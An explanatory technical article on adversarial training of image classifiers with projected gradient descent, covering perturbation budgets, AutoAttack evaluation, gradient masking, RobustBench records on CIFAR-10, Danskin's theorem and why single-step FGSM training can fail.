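# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and why its gains in robust accuracy level off

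## Adversarial examples and how robust accuracy is measured

Adversarial training trains a neural network on deliberately altered inputs so that it makes fewer mistakes when an attacker alters its inputs in the same way. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. A change too small for a person to notice can switch the label an ordinary classifier gives, and a picture with such a change is called an adversarial example. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence, meaning the best of those judged by attacking them rather than by mathematical proof.

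CIFAR-10, the usual test set in this field, consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as plane, car, bird and cat. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a classifier receives each picture as a list of 3,072 numbers. The network combines these with its weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it, to produce a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, which is high when the correct class scores poorly against the others. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply the loss rises or falls as each number changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, take the gradient with respect to the pixels, and move the pixels in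 the direction that raises the loss.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples. For a given picture and a wrong label of their choice, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. An exact search is too hard, so they used a standard optimizer to minimize a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the label flipped. This worked for every picture they tried. AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though the average change was only about 0.0065 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

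Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to the handwritten digits in MNIST that they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to create them. Examples computed against one small network raised the error rate of a differently sized one to 20.3%, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors. Some examples even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the training data, so the weakness could not be specific to one training run. Szegedy and colleagues also tried mixing a pool of such examples into training, which a later section covers.

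### What the attacker may change

To compare networks, researchers need a more exact limit than "too small to notice", so they fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make. They measure the change with a norm, which combines the 3,072 separate pixel changes into one size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

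The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can drop below zero. The attacker can change every pixel in the image this way at once, choosing each value independently.

The usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. This lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by little more than 2/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Scores under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, and the ℓ2 scores are much higher.

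Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, explain that these thresholds come from earlier literature, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. They call robustness within such a budget necessary but not sufficient. This robustness does not mean that a classifier sees images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and showed them to 60 people. On pictures made to set a classifier against another, its choices matched an individual participant's about half the time, which is chance with two options, while the majority choice of the other participants matched about 86% of the time.

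With a budget in place, two percentages describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

robust accuracy = share of test pairs (x, y) such that f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y its label, δ the change and f the classifier's answer. A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier correctly labels all its permitted versions, including the unchanged one, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

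What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change against another network and tries it on the target, as Szegedy and colleagues did with their digits. A black-box attacker may also query the target and see only its outputs. Benchmarks use the white-box setting because a defence that depends on keeping the weights secret fails once they leak. Transfer is also uneven. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between robust networks and from ordinary networks to robust ones, but poorly from robust networks to ordinary ones.

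### Why a test gives only an upper bound

The definition above covers every δ, which is too many to check. Even with whole pixel values only, a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 numbers, so the number of permitted versions can have more than 3,700 digits. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. In practice, a tester runs an attack and counts the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that picture, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack inflates it.

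Proof methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that, for some pictures, no permitted change can switch the label. For large networks this bound is usually far too low. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) reports a much tighter result for a small network built for the purpose. Proof guarantees 32.24% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the standard attacks leave 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. Getting the bounds this close meant accepting a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

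Most people in those years used the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and then returns to the permitted region. The next section describes it in detail. PGD depends on useful gradients. Under gradient masking, the gradients no longer lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist, so the test overestimates the model's robustness.

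Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how little it takes. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class after it converts its scores to probabilities. As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 3 points: p is about 0.95, and the gradient is healthy. Now multiply all scores by 100. Every decision stays exactly the same, so the network is no more robust than before, but the lead is now 300, the rival's probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. The attack has no slope to follow. Croce and Hein saw this in a real network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the cross-entropy attack left 79.67% of pictures standing and a fuller test only 40.22%.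 Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make plain PGD much more accurate. (Atzmon and colleagues had themselves reported 43.17%, so the masking had not misled them by much.)

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the tester to tune. Two of them are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of 2ε, check progress at set points, and halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best value has stalled. After each halving they restart from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed against the scaling problem, the difference of logits ratio:

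DLR = −(score of the correct class − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by 100 does not change the ratio. AutoAttack uses a variant of the ratio that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

FAB, the third attack, also uses gradients, but it looks for the smallest change that switches the label. The tester then checks whether that change fits the budget. Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per picture, and keeps those that help, judging only by the network's output scores. Masked gradients therefore don't hinder it, though it is usually the weakest of the four attacks on a truly robust network.

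A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, the individual attacks reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10%, and together they reduced it to 44.04%. The three gradient attacks nearly agree, which is reassuring. On a network by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the DLR attack reduced it to 0%. Comparing results across attacks can therefore help detect gradient masking, and researchers use it for this purpose. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that FAB and Square Attack found nothing on its networks beyond what the two PGD versions had found, which is consistent with unmasked gradients but doesn't prove that they are unmasked.

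Croce and Hein then used AutoAttack to retest 49 networks from published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but one. It fell by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the original, which came from 180 restarts of PGD, far more computation than AutoAttack uses. Madry and colleagues' network lost only 3 points, from 47.04%. A 2019 network by Wang and Zhang fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, which put it well behind Madry and colleagues' network instead of 20 points ahead. Robust accuracy was also lower than claimed in all nine tests of defences with a random component. Much of the apparent progress of those years was therefore only against weak attacks.

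AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its designers offered it as a minimal test. For example, Xiao and colleagues claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for their network. AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then got 7.40% by running Square Attack 30 times from different random starts. Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, had already done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign that the AutoAttack figure might be too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

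### The record

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, scores every entry with AutoAttack and also lists any lower robust accuracy that another attack has produced. It excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimization loop inside the classifier, because such designs tend to block standard attacks without adding much robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack was still the leaderboard's standard tool.

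The table shows the board's CIFAR-10 scores from ordinary training to the current best. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) is the reference point. The later rows come from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019), *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice et al., 2020), *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023), and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024).

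CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255, from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026:

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | none |
| 2018 | Madry et al. | 87.14% | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | Carmon et al. | 89.69% | 59.53% | real |
| 2020 | Rice et al. | 85.34% | 53.42% | none |
| 2020 | Gowal et al. | 91.10% | 65.87% | real |
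| 2023 | Wang et al. | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson et al. | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

Among entries that list no extra images of either kind in the last column, the highest score is 58.09%, from 2024. The leaderboard seems not to have changed since that year. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey published in July, counts the same 98 robust networks, none later than 2024. It finds that their clean accuracy averages 12 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

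Bunzel's survey lists a different leader, MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues, 2024), at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operator to a finished network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their mean. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But suppressing small variations also flattens gradients. RobustBench lists a second result, from an attack that uses the real network in the forward pass but replaces the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Under that attack, accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the operator. With another base network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 72.08% to 68.94% under this kind of attack, below the 71.07% of the base network alone. On this evidence, the gain came from gradient masking, and 73.71% is the better figure for the record.

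On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best result RobustBench listed at the same budget in April 2026 was 42.66%, again from Wang and colleagues with 50 million synthetic images. MeanSparse raised that network's AutoAttack score to 44.78%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 42.25%. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and its usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The highest ImageNet AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey is 62.12%, for a large Swin transformer with MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower it too. Reznik and colleagues report 62.3% for a Swin transformer of the same size without MeanSparse, but they tested only 1,000 images, so chance alone can shift the result by a point or two.

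## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower the average loss on the training pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation budget. (Their CIFAR-10 network is the 2018 entry in the table above.) The objective becomes:

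min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and the other symbols are as before. The inner maximization, in square brackets, is the search for the permitted change that most raises the loss on one picture. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower that worst loss.

Mądry and colleagues chose this objective because a low value amounts to a guarantee. If the worst-case cross-entropy loss on a picture is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so none can switch the label. Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks, so other attacks might still have succeeded. In practice, the guarantee depends on how well the search for δ finds the worst case. It also covers only the training pictures, and a network can do much worse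 on test pictures.

### One training step

Networks train on small batches of pictures. For each batch, the method holds the weights fixed while it runs PGD on every picture, and then updates the weights once. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, in pixel units from 0 to 255, the procedure is:

```
for each batch of pictures x with labels y:
    δ = a random value in [−8, 8] for every pixel value
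    repeat 7 times:
        g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + 2 · sign(g)
        δ = clip(δ, −8, 8)
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x
    θ = θ − η · gradient of the average L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The attack starts at a new random point in the permitted region each time a picture comes up. When testing a finished network, an attacker may restart PGD many times on one picture and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in doing this during training, because training goes through the whole set many times and each pass uses a new random start.

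The attack uses only the sign of the gradient g, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly 2, regardless of the gradient's size. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. Raw gradients can be thousands of times larger on one picture than on another, so a step size that suited the first would barely change the second.

Projection returns δ to the nearest permitted point. In the ℓ∞ norm, this only requires clipping each value separately. If δ is +7 for some red value and the next step takes it to +9, clipping brings it back to the limit of +8. A second clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255.

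Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, and the permitted range from −8 to 8 is 16 wide, so a value can reach whichever edge the gradient points to from seven out of eight random starts. With steps of 1, many values would not reach the edge, and with steps of 8, the attack could only move between a few widely spaced positions. More steps would make the attack stronger, and Mądry and colleagues used 20 for testing, but each extra step adds computation to training.

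In the last line, η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight update. The update treats the altered pictures like ordinary training pictures with their original labels. The loss doesn't include the unaltered pictures. When the same picture comes up again, the weights are different, and PGD computes a new δ against them. The training examples therefore change with the network, unlike adversarial examples made in advance.

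### The fast gradient sign method

The same procedure with a single step gives an older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It follows from treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels. If g is the gradient at the unaltered picture, then for small changes

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

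Each δᵢ affects only its own term and can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and the full size ε. The best change is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. PGD becomes FGSM if it starts from the picture itself and takes one step of size ε. Taking several smaller steps, and computing a new gradient after each, allows for the curvature that the straight-line approximation ignores.

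The sum in this formula also explains why adversarial changes do much more damage than random noise. If a linear score for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 weights of equal size m, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction, for a total of about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1.7m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave largely linearly, so many tiny changes add up.

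Their experiments fit this explanation. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They trained a network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM examples, recomputing those examples throughout training, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

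These results concern only the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM could classify over 90% of FGSM examples correctly but none of the PGD examples. The next section explains why.

### A linear example

For a linear classifier with two classes, the straight-line approximation is exact, so we can work through the whole procedure by hand. This example has two inputs instead of 3,072, with weights w = (2, −1), input x = (0.5, 0.2) and correct label +1. The classifier predicts +1 when its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is positive. Because the correct label is +1, the score is also the margin, meaning how far it is on the correct side of zero.

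The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier is correct. An attacker with ε = 0.3 lowers the first coordinate of the input, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The altered input, (0.2, 0.5), has a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier is now wrong. The margin fell by 0.9, which is ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × (2 + 1).

Now take w = (1, 0). The margin on the unaltered input is only 0.5, but the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.3 × 1, so a margin of 0.2 remains and the answer stays correct. The largest budget that the classifier withstands is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which is about 0.27 for the first set of weights and 0.5 for the second. The second weight in (2, −1) lets the attacker reduce the margin further and contributes nothing useful on this input.

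With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 1, one training step on the altered input (0.2, 0.5) changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.10, −0.74). The worst-case margin rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so the attack no longer succeeds. A step on the unaltered input would instead give weights of about (2.16, −0.94) and a worst-case margin of −0.04. Both steps move the harmful second weight closer to zero, but the adversarial step moves it about four times as far.

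For this kind of classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the adversarial loss in closed form as log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)), where the margin is that of the unaltered input. Training on the worst case therefore penalizes large weights, much as L¹ weight decay does. But weight decay adds its penalty outside the loss and keeps it at full strength however large the margin is, while the adversarial penalty fades once the worst-case margin is large. On a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, which shows how far ε‖w‖₁ can exceed the usual margin when there are several hundred inputs.

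### Why the update can treat the attack as fixed

Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, but the weight update holds δ fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this in their own method. The sign function it uses is flat everywhere except at zero, so no gradient passes through it, and training cannot account for how the attack will change with the weights. They also trained on smoother attacks that let the gradient through, but these helped less.

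Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from the 1960s, explains why it can be correct to ignore how δ responds to changes in the weights. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted δ reaches at weights θ. If exactly one δ reaches it, the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with that δ held fixed. Intuitively, δ already maximizes the loss, so readjusting it after a very small change in the weights would barely increase the loss.

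The theorem assumes that the permitted region is closed and bounded, which it is here. It also assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights and that this gradient varies continuously. Most image networks violate this second assumption because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches between the two. Mądry and colleagues argued that these kinks take up no volume in the space of weights, so training should almost never land on one.

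A more serious gap is that the theorem requires a δ that maximizes the loss, while PGD finds only a local maximum, where no small change to δ increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues suggested applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss within that region, but a δ outside it may already cause a higher loss, and the argument does not rule out that loss rising. The appendix of *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with kinks, which still needs at least one optimal δ. It also states that a wrong choice of δ can produce a zero gradient, which stops training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its results.

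### The objection of Latorre and colleagues

Even a perfect attack does not guarantee that a training step will lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary, that when several changes tie for the highest loss, an attacker may pick any one of them, and a step against its gradient, if nonzero, will lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Their co-author Cevher presents a counterexample with only a single weight in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*.

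Suppose the loss is θδ, where the attacker can choose any δ between −1 and 1. The attacker picks δ = 1 when θ is positive and δ = −1 when it is negative, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so the attacker may pick δ = 1. The gradient with respect to θ is then 1, and the update lowers θ, say to −0.1. The attacker switches to δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. A smaller learning rate makes this rise smaller but doesn't prevent it.

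The proof of the corollary showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, and concluded from this that it falls in the opposite direction. This step is valid for a smooth function but can fail at a kink, such as that of |θ| at zero, where the function rises in both directions.

In this example, θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, but the same problem can arise when training could still improve the classifier. Consider the linear classifier from above, with w = (1, 0), so that the second input has no effect on the score. An attacker lowers the first input from 0.5 to 0.2 and can set the second anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5 without changing the loss. If the attack returns (0.2, 0.5), a small update of size t gives weights (1 + 0.2t, 0.5t), and the worst-case margin falls from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.01t. The margin falls by the same amount if the attack returns (0.2, −0.1).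 But if it returns (0.2, 0), which is an equally good choice for the attacker, the update raises the margin to 0.2 + 0.04t. Whether the update improves the worst-case margin therefore depends on which of the tied examples the attack returns.

Danskin's theorem, read correctly, implies that an update lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for every tied δ at once. Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), a method for finding such updates. They tested it on CIFAR-10 in networks that used smooth units instead of ReLU and had no batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales signals inside a network. There, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. In networks with ReLU and batch normalization, the usual kind, PGD training did better, and Latorre and colleagues reported that current theory could not explain why.

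How much the objection matters in practice depends on how often ties occur. Exact ties must be rare in a network with millions of weights, but near-ties seem to be common. Cevher shows that repeated attacks on one picture end at changes that lie far apart and have similar losses. A weight update of ordinary size could lower the loss at one of these changes and leave another as the new worst case. Although the corollary is false, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily throughout training, and their networks became more robust.

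Tests on text classifiers don't strengthen the case for DDi. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a test on film reviews with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. DDi training appeared to raise accuracy under this attack from 17.8% to 56.5%. But the trained classifier was extremely confident, which hindered the attack through the same scaling problem that Croce and Hein found in image classifiers. When the researchers rescaled its scores, ran the attack on the rescaled version and tried the resulting texts on the original classifier, accuracy dropped to 18.4%. A classifier trained with a form of PGD lost its apparent gain in the same way, falling from 58.0% to 17.7%, so the problem was not limited to DDi.

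### How well PGD solves the inner problem

A neural network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many peaks. An attack that only climbs uphill could easily get stuck on a low one, and training would then prepare the network for a weaker attacker than the one it will face. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this happens by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, and running each attack until the loss stopped rising.

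The final losses for each picture fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. The runs found more than one peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region would be, and the changes they made to the picture were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. So there were many different adversarial examples, all about equally harmful.

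From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that their search might have missed a much higher peak, and restarts of the same method on ten pictures can't rule that out. Later tests with other methods are better evidence and support the conjecture for this network. Twenty-step PGD left 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack lowered that by less than 2 points. The conjecture fails for networks with masked gradients.

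Results are similar for more recent networks. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran up to 1,000 steps of plain PGD against twelve networks from RobustBench. The PGD estimates of robust accuracy were within 3 percentage points of the leaderboard's on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet they were within 1 point for all but one network.

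Doldo and colleagues also found that PGD often doesn't settle at a maximum. With a fixed step size, the attack can take only a limited set of positions at the edge of the permitted region. When a picture is robust, the loss often keeps rising beyond the edge, so the attack steps out, the projection returns it, and it ends up alternating between two points or, in some cases, repeating a longer cycle. The next step depends only on the current point, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same route. A program can stop the attack there because further steps would change nothing.

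Another objection is that PGD maximizes cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas the attacker wants a wrong answer. Suppose one permitted change gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each, while another gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.50. Only the second change causes an error, but the first has the higher cross-entropy (0.92 against 0.80), so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first.

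Cevher traces this to cross-entropy being an upper bound on the error. Lowering the bound in ordinary training also limits the error, but raising it in an attack need not raise the error. For each wrong class, he and his colleagues instead search for the change that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one, then keep the best of these changes. If the search is exact, this finds an error whenever one exists. On CIFAR-10 it takes nine searches per picture instead of one. Mądry and colleagues found that switching to a loss based on score differences changed little on their own CIFAR-10 network, which kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps, so the flaw in cross-entropy seems to have had little effect there.

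### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10, the larger with layers ten times as wide. The table gives the networks' accuracy at ε = 8.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Smaller, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
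| Wider, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wider, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wider network's robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by about 8 points. Testing with only the seven steps used in training would have given a robust accuracy about 4 points higher.

Transfer attacks were much weaker. Seven-step PGD examples computed on a separately trained copy of the robust network reduced the original network's accuracy to 64.2%. Examples computed on a copy with ordinary training reduced it to 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy.

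On MNIST the perturbation budget was far larger, 0.3 for pixel values between 0 and 1, and training used 40 attack steps of size 0.01. The resulting network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images. A 40-step attack run once reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, and the strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced it to 89.3%. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design from 99.2% to 6.4%.

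The result on MNIST is much better partly because its pictures are almost entirely black and white. Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their robust network and found that it used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three set pixel values below a threshold to zero and passed on the rest. A change of 0.3 can't push a black pixel over a high enough threshold, so the layer removes much of the attacker's effect. Colour photographs have meaningful values across the whole range, so a threshold would destroy much of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog. Even on MNIST, thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD caused it to misclassify every test picture.

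### Why small networks fail

Robust classification needs a larger network than ordinary classification. The network has to separate the boxes of permitted changes around the training pictures, rather than just the pictures themselves, and this can require a much more complicated boundary between classes.

Mądry and colleagues started with a small MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. With ordinary training, even the small networks learned to classify digits. When trained against PGD, the smallest ones gave the same answer for every image.

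The objective explains this collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. A small network that classifies unaltered digits well but cannot resist the attack has a worst-case loss of about 4.6 if PGD typically reduces the probability of the correct digit to 1%. Training therefore moves towards the network that ignores its input, because its loss is lower.

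Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss in training. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. Mądry and colleagues expected still larger networks to improve the result, and later experiments on model size confirmed this.

### What a training step costs

The attack takes up most of the computing time. If a forward pass, which turns a picture into scores, is one unit of work, the backward pass in ordinary training takes about one unit to carry the gradient back through the layers and another to compute the gradient for the weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3 units per picture.

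Each step of PGD needs a forward pass and only half of the backward pass, because the weights stay fixed and their gradients aren't needed. This takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Seven steps and one weight update take as much as 17 forward passes, or 5.7 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. A program that also computes the weight gradients during the attack, and then discards them, takes as much as 24 forward passes, or 8 times the arithmetic of ordinary training. Actual running times vary with the hardware.

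Training with a ten-step attack, as is done for many later networks, takes 23 units, or 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some training losses, such as TRADES, also include the unaltered picture, which adds 3 units and brings the ratio to 8.7. Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network holds the CIFAR-10 record, estimate that training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

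In Doldo and colleagues' experiments, stopping PGD when it started to cycle reduced the number of steps in testing by up to 96% with exactly the same robust accuracy, though the reduction was less than 2% on two CIFAR-100 networks. They suggested that adversarial training could benefit too, but their tests allowed up to 1,000 steps per picture. On pictures where PGD failed to fool the network, the median run lasted at least 33 steps for every network, even on CIFAR-10, where the step size was the same as Mądry and colleagues'. A training attack of seven or ten steps will therefore usually finish before a cycle can be detected.

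Their program also stopped as soon as the network misclassified a picture, typically after two or three steps. PGD continues after the first error to find a higher loss. Stopping at that error would also save time in training, but the network would then train on examples that only just cross the decision boundary.

The surest way to reduce the computation is to take fewer steps. Training with FGSM, which takes a single step, uses about 5 units of computation per picture, or 1.7 times as much as ordinary training, so researchers have a strong incentive to make single-step training work.

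## What goes wrong when the training attack is too weak

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but not PGD. This happened because FGSM computes its change to a picture from the gradient of the network being trained, so each weight update also alters the attack. Training can therefore lower the loss on FGSM examples either by making the network robust or by bending the loss surface around each picture so that FGSM misses the harmful changes.

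Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, wrote down both outcomes. If δ_FGSM is the change that FGSM computes, a robust network satisfies

L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≈ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0

and a network that has only disabled the attack satisfies

L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A network can reach a low loss on FGSM examples in two ways. Either even the worst permitted change causes almost no loss, or the loss is low at the point FGSM reaches and high somewhere else in the permitted region. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. It is global because training measures only the loss on FGSM examples, which a large enough network can bring close to zero either way. A better optimizer would not help, since the weights already minimize the training loss.

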